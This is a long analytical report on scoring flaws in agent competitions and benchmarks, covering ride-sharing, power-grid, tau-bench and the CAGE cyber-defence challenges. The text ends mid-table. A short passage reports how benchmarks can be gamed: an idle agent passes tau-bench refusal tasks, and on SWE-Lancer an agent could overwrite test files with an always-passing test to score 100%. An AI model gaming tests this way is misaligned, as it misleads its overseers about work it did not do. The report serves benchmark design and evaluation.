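Patches are not scarce in the reward as the organisers describe it, although the word "efficient" suggests they are. Points depend on the condition of the network, and a patch takes one step, the same as monitoring or moving. Zana Cyber patched less and used those steps for other actions.

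How impressive the result looks therefore depends on the denominator. Over the three configurations, Zana Cyber gained 948 points relative to the no-op policy and "patched" gained 806. Dividing by the share of steps spent patching gives Zana Cyber 246 points per percentage point and "patched" 122, so the winner looks twice as efficient. But the random policy gets 134, ahead of both "patched" and "exploited", which gets 94. The random policy's gain of 152 points is uncertain, since the two returns used to calculate it each have margins above 90. Still, a measure that can put random play above a sensible heuristic is a poor measure of skill, and this one favours policies that patch rarely. Dividing by the steps on which a defender could act is fairer. All the defenders had about the same number of those, so Zana Cyber comes out 18% ahead of "patched".

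Monitoring may have improved Zana Cyber's patching, because a defender that hasn't monitored recently may patch a subnetwork that no longer needs it. But Zana Cyber also scored its options differently from the heuristics and moved less, and any of these differences could explain its lead. To test the monitoring explanation, the organisers could use the simulator's record of the true state to check how often each policy patched an exploited subnetwork, and how many steps had passed since it last monitored. They could also rerun Zana Cyber with the same scoring formula but limit its monitoring to the heuristics' rate. If its lead disappeared, the extra monitoring was responsible.

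## Ride-sharing in 2026: when the idle policy gets the best figure

In the 2025 tracks, the no-op and random policies served as baselines for the entries. Organisers can also use them to test the scoring rule before any entry arrives, because a no-op policy delivers no passengers and a random policy delivers them only by luck. If the rule ranks one of these above a policy that plainly does the job, either inaction is the best play, as in the Atari version of Tennis, or the rule rewards something its designers didn't intend.

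### One entry and six reference policies

The second MOASEI competition took place in Paphos, Cyprus, on 25 May 2026. Eight teams registered, but only one, DLC, submitted a final entry. It competed in the ride-sharing track, where passengers appear on a grid over time and drivers can accept a passenger, pick one up, drop one off or do nothing. A completed trip earns a fare, typically the grid distance from start to destination, and all the drivers receive a penalty for waiting passengers. DLC plans routes for all the drivers together and replans whenever a new passenger appears.

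Patino and colleagues put more weight than in 2025 on measures of the task itself, such as completed trips, waiting time and ride time. They compared DLC with six reference policies over 213 matched episodes in six configurations. Entrants had received three of these configurations for training. The reference policies were a no-op policy, a random policy, two "first in, first out" (FIFO) rules, which serve passengers in order of arrival, and two greedy rules, which take whatever looks best at the moment. The organisers label the variants "focus" and "global" without explaining the difference. The table gives averages per episode, with times presumably in simulator steps.

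| Policy | Completed trips | Waiting time | Ride time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 7.40 | 31.28 | 48.55 |
| FIFO (focus) | 10.80 | 39.72 | 14.21 |
| FIFO (global) | 10.07 | 36.75 | 17.91 |
| Greedy (focus) | 14.54 | 30.04 | 12.07 |
| Greedy (global) | 15.38 | 25.48 | 12.14 |
| DLC (planner) | 13.62 | 24.13 | 34.87 |

DLC completed 11% fewer trips than the best greedy rule. Its passengers waited 1.35 steps less but rode nearly three times as long. If waiting ends when the ride begins, a DLC passenger spent 59 steps waiting and riding, compared with 38 under the best greedy rule and about 54 under either FIFO rule.

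The shortfall in trips is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.13 trips if the episodes are independent. The lead in waiting time is less certain because it may depend on which six configurations the organisers chose. DLC's average wait ranged from 16.12 steps in one configuration to 28.12 in another.

Patino and colleagues suggest that DLC may accept and complete more trips but take longer routes. That could explain how DLC compares with the FIFO rules, but the greedy rules completed more trips than DLC, and their rides were about a third as long. The organisers published no action shares in 2026, so readers can't check how often DLC's drivers accepted a new passenger while already carrying others.

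### How refusing passengers shortens the wait

The no-op policy has the lowest figure in both time columns. Patino and colleagues explain that they reported zeros because the policy completed no trips. An average over no trips is undefined, so the 0.00 is only a placeholder. Any passengers were still waiting when the episode ended.

A ranking by waiting time alone would put the no-op policy first and DLC second. The random policy would come fifth of seven, ahead of both FIFO rules, although it completed about 3 fewer trips than either. This is probably because its average leaves out the passengers it never serves, while the FIFO rules eventually serve people who have waited a long time, which raises their average waiting time.

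Printing a dash instead of 0.00 would remove the no-op policy from the ranking, but the metric would still reward refusing passengers. A driver who accepts one passenger standing next to the car, delivers that passenger after a one-step wait, and refuses everyone else would get a genuine average wait of 1.00, far better than DLC's 24.13.

Reporting completions alongside waiting time makes the refusals visible. *RideSkill* (2026), a study of ride-sharing algorithms, also does this, with columns for service and completion beside those for waiting and riding. That may be enough for a human reader, but a leaderboard needs a single order, which two columns don't provide. In the figures as printed, no policy beats the no-op policy on both measures, because the no-op policy's waiting time is already zero.

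Organisers could require a minimum number of completed trips before they compare waiting times. They could also charge a waiting time for every passenger left unserved. Suppose each episode has 20 passengers and each unserved one counts as a wait of 60 steps. Multiplying out the averages in the table gives roughly these results:

| Policy | Average wait, counting unserved passengers |
|---|---|
| Greedy (global) | 33.5 |
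| DLC | 35.6 |
| Greedy (focus) | 38.2 |
| FIFO (global) | 48.3 |
| FIFO (focus) | 49.1 |
| Random | 49.4 |
| No-op | 60.0 |

The no-op policy now comes last, with random just above it. The best greedy rule also overtakes DLC, as it does whenever the charge exceeds about 36 steps, however many passengers there are. The size of the charge can therefore decide the winner, so organisers should publish it before entrants start work. Patino and colleagues similarly ask that future leaderboards state the weight given to completions, waiting time, ride time, fares and reward.

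The competition's reward already includes a penalty for waiting passengers, so refusing them lowers the reward. The loophole is in the average waiting time, which the organisers highlighted because it is easier to interpret.

The same problem arises whenever an average leaves out unfinished work. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents take psychology experiments in a web browser. The leaderboard gives a task 0 if it returns no scores, because averaging only the remaining tasks would reward a model for abandoning the ones it does badly on.

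### Scores measured from the idle policy

Some competitions publish the idle result alongside the entries. RoboCup's rescue league simulates a city after a disaster, and its results for the 2012 Dutch Open include a row called "Baseline (No Agents)". The baseline came last on all ten maps, so the scoring rule did not favour idling. Its total was 64.90, against 239.42 for FC-Portugal and 318.66 for Kaveh, the winner. The row also helps show how much the agents contributed to each score. Kaveh scored about the same on the maps Kobe1 (74.43) and Paris1 (73.29), but the baseline scored 50.33 on Kobe1 and 0.73 on Paris1. Kaveh's agents therefore added about 24 points on Kobe1 and 73 on Paris1.

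The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions score agents against one that does nothing. Agents keep a simulated electricity grid running by rerouting power or changing how much each plant produces. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which tested agents on 24 week-long scenarios. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching the do-nothing agent scored 0, and surviving the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) had used the same zero point in revised scores for an earlier competition, and set the maximum at the result of an all-knowing "oracle".

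A negative score then means the agent did worse than doing nothing, which a raw total would not show. The zero point can also distort the scale. Marot and colleagues found it "a bit too harsh" at times, because agents could lose up to 20 points over a few steps. As a simplified example, suppose the score depends only on survival time and the do-nothing agent blacks out after 10 of a week's 2,016 steps. An agent that fails two steps earlier scores −20, since 100 points cover those first 10 steps. An agent that lasts two steps longer than the do-nothing agent gains less than 0.1, since 80 points cover the other 2,006.

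The do-nothing agent is a good minimum baseline here because doing nothing works badly on these grids. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), it came last in all four set-ups, which were small and larger grids, each with and without an opponent that attacks the grid.

Even so, the best agents acted rarely. In the track with an opponent, the 2020 winner scored 59.26 and reconfigured substations 299 times over all the scenarios. That is 0.6% of the 48,384 steps it would have played had it survived every week. The true share of active steps was higher, because the agent blacked out in some weeks and the count leaves out other actions, such as changes in production. The second-placed agent made 173 reconfigurations and scored slightly more than the third, which made 296. The top teams also wrote rules into their agents, such as doing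 nothing while no line was close to its limit. On this evidence, a winning agent can have an action profile close to that of the do-nothing agent.

### Passing by doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests whether language-model agents can serve airline and retail customers while following company rules. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent on it that returned an empty response at once. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which actually talked to the customers, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

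The benchmark included requests that an agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The grader checked the final state of the customer database and sometimes whether the reply contained certain text. For many refusals, the correct final state was an unchanged database and no text was required, so an agent that did nothing passed just as one that looked up the ticket, read the rules and declined did.

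Repeating the tasks would have made the idle agent look even better. τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. An agent that sometimes fails tends to score lower with more attempts, while the idle agent stays at 38%.

Tasks that call for refusal are worth keeping because a real airline agent has to turn some customers down. The designers could require the agent to state the correct reason, or pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the agent should grant. An agent that always refuses would fail one request in each pair. A patch announced in the checklist's code repository, *agentic benchmarks*, stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%.

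Under the resulting checklist, which the UIUC Kang Lab published online, benchmark developers should report results for trivial agents, "e.g., one that does nothing". Zhu and colleagues assessed ten well-known benchmarks and found that some, including WebArena, OSWorld and MLE-bench, did not report such results. Some newer benchmarks do report them. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks across online services, reports that an agent giving one fixed, uninformative reply succeeds on 0 of 397 tasks.

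### What a random policy adds, and what both tests miss

A random policy can expose flaws that an idle one can't, because it produces some of every behaviour. Fernandez and colleagues ran an agent that pressed a random valid key on every trial. It completed every session, while the best of the four main models averaged 0.936 on the completion score, so a ranking by completion alone would have put random key-pressing first. It also passed some of the tests for human-like behaviour too easily. To pass one of these, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent only had to cooperate once, so any share of that action above zero was enough. The researchers replaced this test with one based on a conditional action frequency, which required the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent had cooperated. The random agent then passed in none of nine sessions. An agent that cooperates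 in every round would still pass, even though it ignores its opponent.

The random policy can win even when the rule is sound. In CogArena's foraging task, an agent harvests a patch with dwindling rewards and has to decide when to move on. All four models scored below the random agent's 32.6 out of 100. They chose to stay on 96% of decisions and lost reward by harvesting depleted patches. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its single session, which suggests that the task rewards good play and that the four models played badly.

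A known good solution helps distinguish a faulty scoring rule from a weak entrant. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can repair broken software services. They accept a task only if a scripted correct repair passes and a run that does nothing fails. They also have adversarial agents look for ways to cheat, because a grader can meet both conditions and still have a loophole.

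Zhu and colleagues found a loophole of this kind in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. An agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Exploiting this flaw takes skill, so neither an idle agent nor a random one would have revealed it. The idle agent would leave the tests alone and fail, and the random agent would be very unlikely to find the right file.

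A policy could exploit the ride-sharing measures in a similar way, even with completions and waiting time paired. It could collect every passenger quickly and then drive them around for a long time before dropping them off. Waits would be short, and the policy would complete every trip if it delivered everyone before the episode ended. Comparisons with the no-op and random policies wouldn't expose this problem, because the no-op policy never picks anyone up and the random policy collects passengers too slowly to benefit. DLC's short waits and long rides are consistent with this strategy, but a policy that legitimately pools several passengers in one car would also produce them. Including ride time in the ranking would penalize long detours in either case.

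## CAGE Challenge 2: similar scores from different action mixes

The results of the second CAGE Challenge, a 2022 network defence competition, include action shares, unlike the 2026 MOASEI results. The organisers recorded every action of the defenders they evaluated and charted the shares for some of those defenders. Other researchers later examined two of the defenders alongside the simulator's true state, so readers can check the conclusions the organisers drew from their charts.

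CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2 is part of a competition series from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), an international defence research partnership. According to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022), entries opened on 1 April 2022 and closed on 11 July. Entrants submitted eighteen defenders, and the organisers could evaluate sixteen.

### The network, its attackers and the defender's actions

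*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' account of the challenge. The simulated network has 13 machines in three groups: five user machines; three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine; and an operational server with three operational hosts. The attacker starts each episode with root access, meaning full control, on one user machine that the defender can't clean. It takes over another machine by finding it, scanning its services, exploiting a weakness and then escalating from user-level access to root. It aims to reach and disrupt the operational server.

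The simulator has three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take over every machine in one group before moving to the next. The third does nothing. CAGE papers call it Sleep, but this report calls it the idle attacker because the defender's no-op is also named Sleep. The simulator also includes ordinary users whose activity sets off false alarms.

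On each step the defender picks one of these actions:

- Sleep does nothing.
- Monitor scans the whole network for signs of attack.
- Analyse inspects one machine closely.
- Remove clears an intruder from one machine, but fails if the intruder has root access.
- Restore returns one machine to a clean state, even from root access.
- A decoy action sets up a fake service on one machine, and the attacker wastes steps on it. There are eight kinds.

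Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other eleven action types can each target any of 13 machines, so a policy has 145 choices at each step. A policy that picks uniformly at random among these places decoys on 72% of steps, uses Analyse, Remove and Restore on 9% each, and sleeps on less than 1%. A profile full of decoys can therefore be close to random play. Every action in Challenge 2 takes one step, whereas a Restore takes five in the later CAGE Challenge 4, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026).

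### Only Restore has a price

The defender's reward on each step is

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − Restore − 10 × Impact.

H is the number of ordinary hosts where the attacker has root access, and the formula subtracts 1 for the machine where the attacker always starts. S is the number of servers where the attacker has root access. Restore, the only defender action in the formula, is 1 if the defender restored a machine on that step. Impact is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

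The organisers ran each defender for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at each episode length (30, 50 and 100 steps). The final score is the sum of the nine average returns, and the best possible score is 0.

Against the idle attacker, only a Restore can lower the return, and each one lowers it by 1, so we can calculate Restore's share of a policy's actions from published scores. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the organisers' reference scores, with a total for each policy and separate results for the two active attackers. Subtracting those results from the total gives the score against the idle attacker, and dividing the number of Restores by 180, the sum of the three episode lengths, gives the share.

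| Reference policy | Total score | Against B-line and Meander | Against the idle attacker | Implied share of Restore there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | −3,112.20 | −3,112.19 | about 0 | 0% |
| Random | −2,015.61 | −1,999.41 | −16.20 | 9.0% |
| Heuristic Restore | −823.89 | −658.39 | −165.50 | 92% |
| Basic learned policy | −95.47 | −95.42 | about 0 | about 0% |

The random policy chose Restore on 9.0% of steps, as expected from a uniform choice among 145 actions, 13 of which are Restores. The heuristic, which uses only Restore, restored on 92% of steps although nobody was attacking, presumably because it reacted to false alarms. Restoring so often also hurt its score under attack. Against Meander over 30 steps, it scored −44.29, worse than the −39.31 for doing nothing.

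Almost all the submitted defenders scored exactly 0 against the idle attacker. Kiely and colleagues concluded that the defenders recognised there was no threat. That is fair for a defender that restores machines when it is under attack, but the score alone doesn't establish it, because the Sleep policy also scores 0 there without recognising anything.

### Free actions as filler

The other actions carry no point penalty, but each uses up a step. If the defender sleeps when it should have placed a decoy, it may lose points later. On many steps, however, the network is clean and the useful decoys are already in place, so no penalty-free action would change the outcome. The defender can then fill the step with Sleep, Monitor, or an attempt to remove an intruder from a machine that has none, and its score will be the same.

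Suppose a defender in a 100-step episode needs 20 steps for decoys and 10 for responding to intrusions, and on the other 70 any action without a penalty has the same effect on the return. If one defender uses Sleep on those 70 steps and another uses Remove, their returns are identical, but the total variation distance between their action profiles is 0.70. In general, the profiles of two policies with the same return can differ by at least the share of steps on which the choice of action doesn't affect the return.

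Training does little to determine the mix of actions on those steps. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than expected. When several actions lead to the same return, training doesn't consistently push the policy towards any one of them, so the choice may depend on the network's random starting weights or on noise in the training episodes.

*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), a corrected version of the simulator, lists which decoys suit which machine. Of the 104 decoy-machine pairs a defender can select, 37 are on the list. If the list is complete, the other 67 decoy actions can never help, so almost half of the defender's 145 choices are filler.

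### The organisers' charts

Kiely and colleagues used radar charts, which plot each action type's share along its own spoke, to compare the three best-scoring defenders, Agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1 used comparatively few decoys and relied on Analyse and Remove. Agents 2 and 3 used many decoys, but Agent 2 concentrated on four kinds while Agent 3 used six.

The organisers published a confidence interval for each defender against each active attacker at each episode length. The midpoints add up to −54.56, −56.91 and −57.08 for the three agents. The agents had clearly different action mixes but scored nearly the same, given that a basic learned policy scores −95 and inaction scores −3,112.

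According to the organisers, a decoy takes the defender one step to set up and usually uses up at least two of the attacker's. They said Analyse and Remove would let a defender find an intruder and remove it before it gained root access, and they judged this approach "highly effective", provided that the defender correctly identified the machine under attack.

The organisers also warned against concluding too much from the charts. Agents 1 and 5 had similar charts, but without information about states or observations, the organisers could not tell whether the two strategies were alike. The scores give some reason to doubt that they were. Agent 5's total was −57.45, which is 2.9 points worse than Agent 1's and 0.4 points from that of Agent 3, whose chart looked different. Against Meander, the confidence intervals of Agents 1 and 5 don't overlap at any episode length.

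An unusual action mix did not indicate how well an agent performed either. Among the hierarchical defenders, in which one policy directs others, Agents 1 and 14 had the action mixes least like the rest. Agent 1 had the best total score in the competition, but Agent 14 lost about 58 points against Meander over 100 steps, compared with about 17 for Agent 1.

Some differences between the charts may not reflect different behaviour. Emerson and colleagues found that the original simulator wrongly identified the decoy for one service, Vsftpd, as the decoy for another, Apache. Counting the kinds of decoy a defender selected could therefore overstate how many kinds it placed.

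### Why the mix changed with episode length and attacker

Agent 1 used a larger share of decoys in short episodes and a larger share of Analyse and Remove in long ones. Kiely and colleagues suggested that the best strategy may change in the later stages of an episode. This could explain the difference even if the defender doesn't know how long the episode will last. A defender following the same rule every time, placing decoys for 15 steps and then switching to Analyse and Remove, would have a decoy share of 50% in a 30-step episode, 30% in a 50-step one and 15% in a 100-step one. A chart of action shares by step number would show any such switch directly.

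The mix also changed with the attacker. Agent 2 placed many Femitter decoys against B-line, but used more kinds of decoys and restored more machines against Meander. Agent 2 is an ensemble of trained networks that vote on each action, and it has no separate part for identifying the attacker. The same voting rule produced both profiles because the two attackers created different situations.

Femitter is a sensible choice against B-line. According to the CybORG++ developers' guide, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page, every route to the operational server runs through one enterprise server, Enterprise 2. Femitter is the only decoy listed for that machine.

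But when Femitter makes up a large share of an agent's actions, many of those actions probably had no effect. The decoy works on only three machines, and Emerson and colleagues report that a bug made it impossible to remove once placed. Three placements would then be enough for a whole episode, or 3% of the actions in a 100-step episode. Any further Femitter actions would be repeats or would target machines where the decoy doesn't work. So the chart can suggest a good choice of decoy and still greatly overstate how much the decoys contributed.

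### Matching the organisers' agents to the leaderboard

The later analysis covers Cardiff University's entry, the winner according to TTCP's *cage challenge* page. Kiely and colleagues didn't name the teams behind their numbered agents, so their reading of Agent 1 can be compared with the later one only if Agent 1 is the Cardiff entry, which the totals make nearly certain. The leaderboard scores in the table come from Wolk and colleagues, a team at Apple that entered six defenders. The Mindrake team won the first CAGE Challenge.

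| Organisers' label | Sum of interval midpoints | Matching entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −54.56 | Cardiff, 1st | −54.57 |
| Agent 2 | −56.91 | Apple's Multi-Ensemble, 2nd | −57.14 |
| Agent 3 | −57.08 | Mindrake, 3rd | −57.05 |
| Agent 4 | −57.29 | Mindrake, 4th | −57.29 |
| Agent 5 | −57.45 | Mindrake, 5th | −57.46 |

The descriptions of Agent 1 and Cardiff's entry also agree. The organisers list Agent 1 as a hierarchical policy with a hand-written component, and Wolk and colleagues describe Cardiff's entry as hierarchical. No defender other than Agent 1 has a total within two points of Cardiff's score.

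### Removes with nothing to remove

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed the Cardiff entry and one other open-source defender. They tracked the true state of each machine, so they could check whether an action had anything to work on.

Excluding episodes against the idle attacker, about 56% of Cardiff's actions were Removes. Remove could work only on a machine where the attacker had user-level access but not root, and Removes on such machines made up 0.26% of all actions. So about one Remove in 215, or 0.46%, had a chance of success. In a typical 100-step episode, Cardiff would have used Remove about 56 times, but a Remove would have had a chance of success only about once every four episodes.

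This contradicts the organisers' explanation of Agent 1 but not their chart, since the defender did choose Remove very often. It was in a position to remove an intruder before they gained root access only 0.26 times per 100 steps, which is too rarely to explain its success. If each of those Removes had worked and saved the defender one Restore, it would have saved about a quarter of a point per episode, while Cardiff lost about 15 points in an average 100-step episode against the active attackers. A Remove that stopped an attack from spreading would save more, but very few Removes could have done that.

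Cardiff's policy can still be good despite the low success rate. Remove carries no penalty and occasionally helps, so on a quiet step it is at least as good as Sleep. It is also a reasonable precaution, because the defender sees false alarms and misses some real intrusions. According to the guide on Ecosyste.ms, the chance of detecting most exploits is 95%.

The defender also had little feedback for learning when Remove worked. According to the same guide, the original simulator reported every Remove as successful, and the defender's observation showed that it had used Remove on a machine but not the result. An evaluator who filtered the log for "successful" actions would therefore have kept all the useless Removes.

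The 0.26% figure also doesn't show how many opportunities Cardiff missed. If a machine with a removable intruder was present on 0.3% of steps, Cardiff used Remove on 87% of its opportunities, but if one was present on 5% of steps, it did so on only 5%. An evaluator needs a different conditional action frequency to distinguish these cases, the share of Remove among steps when a removable intruder is present.

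### Were the Restores wasted?

Claypoole and colleagues found that about 65–70% of Restores hit machines where Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked. That is a share of Restores, not of all actions, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.26%. But if it holds for Cardiff, and Cardiff restored on just 1% of its steps, then Restores on removable intruders would make up at least 0.65% of its actions, two and a half times the share of Removes on such intruders. On these assumptions, Cardiff usually chose Restore when there was an intruder it could have removed, and most of its Removes were on machines with no intruder to remove.

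An unnecessary Restore is penalised by one point, unlike an unnecessary Remove. Cardiff lost an average of 13.8 points per 100-step episode against B-line and 16.6 against Meander. Every term in the reward is zero or negative, so Cardiff can't have averaged more than those numbers of Restores per episode. If Restores accounted for all of those losses, replacing 65–70% of the Restores with successful Removes would have reduced the loss by about 10 points per episode. The actual reduction would be smaller because some of the loss came from the attacker's root access.

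It may be much smaller, because the defender and the attacker choose their actions at the same time. According to the guide, if the attacker escalates to root on the same step as the defender uses Remove, the escalation takes precedence, but Restore takes precedence over an escalation. Remove can therefore fail on a machine where it looked sufficient at the start of the step.

The better choice depends on the probability q that the attacker escalates on that step. The defender always loses 1 point by using Restore. On a server, the defender loses 2 points if Remove fails, 1 for the attacker's root access and 1 for the Restore that is then needed. Remove therefore loses 2q points on average, which is less than Restore only if q is below 50%. On a user machine, the defender loses only 0.1 points per step for root access, so Remove loses 1.1q points on average and is better unless q is above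 91%. These calculations ignore further spread of the attack, which would favour Restore.

An attacker that has just exploited a machine normally escalates next, so q may be high just when the defender reacts. Some of the apparently wasted Restores were probably worth the penalty, particularly on servers. An evaluator could settle this by counting only the Restores on removable intruders where the attacker was not escalating on the same step.

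Cardiff's play left some room for improvement. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) introduced a planning method that outperformed earlier methods, and *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) reports a learned defender that outperforms Cardiff's. Neither result shows that unnecessary Restores were the weakness.

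### Pooling across attackers

Claypoole and colleagues also found that the defender chose Sleep only against the idle attacker. Pooling all three attackers into one profile makes Sleep falsely appear to be a common response to attacks.

The competition's schedule makes this effect large, because a third of all steps are against the idle attacker. If Cardiff slept on all of those steps, Sleep would make up 33% of its pooled profile, and Remove would fall from 56% to 37% because the same number of Removes would be spread over 50% more steps. A reader could take the pooled profile for a defender that is passive a third of the time. Separate profiles would show 100% Sleep against the idle attacker and 0% against the others, which is sensible because the idle attacker does nothing that needs a response.

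Pooling can also hide whether a defender tells its attackers apart. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes Mindrake's winning entry in the first CAGE Challenge. The team trained one specialist policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a controller that chooses between them at every step. The trained controller averaged −8.43 over the two attackers, while a controller that picked a specialist at random averaged −37.6.

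If the two attackers appear equally often, a good controller and the random controller both use each specialist about half the time. Their pooled action profiles could therefore be much closer than their scores, although the specialists also face different situations when the controller picks the wrong specialist. The difference would be much clearer against a single attacker, because the good controller would mostly use the matching specialist while the random controller would still use each about half the time.

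### Counting wrong actions

In Apple's six entries, Wolk and colleagues counted four kinds of action that are clearly wrong or at least unhelpful. This is simpler than tracking the state of every machine and deciding what the best action would have been.

- A wrong Restore is a Restore on a machine that the attacker hasn't compromised.
- A wrong Remove is a Remove on such a machine.
- Bad targeting is any action on a machine that the attacker can't reach.
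- Sleep is always on the list, because the counts cover only the two active attackers.

This still requires the true state, but only to answer a few yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average number of wrong actions per episode, over 500 episodes against B-line and 500 against Meander. Each episode has 100 steps, so each count is also the percentage of steps with a wrong action.

| Defender | Total score | Wrong Restores | Wrong Removes | Bad targeting | Sleep |
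|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.14 | 0.23 | 1.40 | 4.72 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble | −58.62 | 0.49 | 2.46 | 4.16 | 1.18 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.91 | 0.28 | 6.27 | 3.66 | 0 |
| Transfer Learning + Embedding | −72.26 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.44 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 11.04 | 1.19 |
| HPPO | −120.15 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six use PPO for training. HPPO is a hierarchical version in which one policy picks the type of action and another picks the target.

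Wrong Restores are rare for every defender, at less than one per episode, while the frequency of mistakes that carry no penalty varies widely. Wolk and colleagues attributed this to the penalty for using Restore, which gives a defender a reason to learn when not to use it. Wrong Restores account for only 1–3% of the points that each defender lost over 100 steps, so they explain little of the difference in scores.

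Mistakes that carry no penalty don't explain the scores either. HPPO took almost no wrong actions but had by far the worst score of the six defenders. Wolk and colleagues concluded that the counts were not a helpful proxy for performance. When the four columns are added together, the rank correlation between fewer wrong actions and a better score is −0.03, though this total may count some actions twice. Without HPPO the correlation is 0.7, but that rests on only five defenders.

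HPPO did well on these counts because it used Monitor far more than the others did, and Monitor never counts as wrong. A defender that monitored on every step would have a zero in all four columns, but it would score about as badly as the Sleep policy (−3,112) because monitoring does nothing to stop an attack. Apart from Sleep, the list leaves out mistakes that a defender makes by failing to act.

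Cardiff, the winner, would probably have done badly on the same test. It used Remove about 56 times per 100-step episode, almost always where it couldn't work. Some of those Removes may have been on machines where the attacker had root control, and Wolk and colleagues would not count those as wrong. But if even a quarter were on clean machines, Cardiff made about 14 wrong Removes per episode, more than twice as many as any of Apple's six entries.

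Counting missed actions as well would make the test more informative. An evaluator could record how many steps the attacker kept root access on a server before the defender restored it, or how often the attacker reached a machine where the defender could have placed a decoy but hadn't. Wolk and colleagues suspected the decoys were what mattered. All their defenders except HPPO used decoys more than any other type of action, but they preferred different kinds. The team thought the placement of decoys was probably important too, and neither the action shares nor the counts of wrong actions measure placement.

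## CAGE Challenge 4: actions requested and actions carried out

In CAGE Challenge 4, held in 2024, most defensive actions take more than one step, unlike those in Challenge 2. The simulator ignores any new action a defender requests before its previous one has finished. Counts of requested actions can therefore differ widely from counts of executed actions, and authors often don't state which they published.

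### Five defenders and actions that take time

The organisers designed the challenge to test multi-agent reinforcement learning on an enterprise network (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page, the team has five defenders. Four protect one security zone each, and the fifth protects the three zones of a headquarters. Each zone has 4 to 16 machines, and the number changes between episodes. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the team can never remove the attacker completely.

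The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, when they use a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases, and the penalties vary by phase. When a user in Operational Zone A can't work, for example, the team normally loses 1 point, but it loses 10 in the second phase.

Sleep, Monitor, and blocking or allowing traffic between zones each take one step. Analyse and placing a decoy each take two steps, Remove takes three, and Restore takes five. Monitor also runs automatically on every step, so choosing it adds nothing.

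Under the rules, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before starting another. In their November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski traced how the simulator handles agents that don't wait. On every step the simulator takes a request for each defender, but it stores the request only if that defender has no action in progress. Otherwise it drops the request without queuing it or returning an error, and records Sleep for that step. The maintainers describe this as intended. The observation vector they document doesn't show whether a defender is busy, so a policy that relies on it must track how long its actions take.

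*NetForge RL* (2026), a newer network defence simulator, also has actions that take time and allows each agent only one at a time, so its users must make the same choice about what to count.

### One episode, four action profiles

Suppose that during a 500-step episode a defender carries out ten Restores of five steps each and 100 Analyses of two steps each. These fill 250 steps, and it chooses Sleep on the other 250. Suppose also that its policy requests another Restore on every step when it is busy, and the simulator drops all of those requests.

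| What is counted | Restore | Analyse | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions, with busy steps recorded as Sleep | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Time occupied by each action | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Choices made while free to act | 2.8% | 27.8% | 69.4% |
| Requests | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The defender does the same things to the network in all four rows. The ten Restores make up 2% of steps if each counts once and 10% if each counts for as long as it lasts. Counting repeated requests raises the share to 30%, because the defender requests a Restore on each of the 140 steps when it is busy. Those steps are forced no-ops and make up more than a third of the Sleep actions in the executed record.

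Counts of executed actions best show what happened to the network, and time occupied best shows how busy the defender was. Choices made while the defender was free describe the policy best, because they exclude the steps on which the policy could not change anything. Counts of requested actions are mainly useful for finding wasted requests.

### The TERLA study

In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) published action shares for six kinds of defender. They wanted a policy that could move between networks of different sizes without retraining, so they extended PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm. They call their extensions TERLA.

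TERLA converts the network into a fixed-size summary and gives the policy only five choices. It can do nothing, Analyse the least compromised machine, or use Remove, Restore or a decoy on the most compromised one. A fixed rule identifies the most compromised machine from the alerts. A TERLA policy fits a zone of any size, so Dudman and Bull tested both five separately trained policies and copies of a single policy in all five positions.

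They also changed the training in two ways. "Action waiting" withholds observations from a defender while it is busy, so its policy makes no requests that the simulator would drop. "Reward shaping" replaces the shared team reward with one based on the condition of the defender's own zone. To check whether these changes alone were enough, they trained PPO with both but without the rest of TERLA. The table gives returns over 100 episodes, all measured with the competition's original reward.

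| Defenders | Mean return | Standard deviation |
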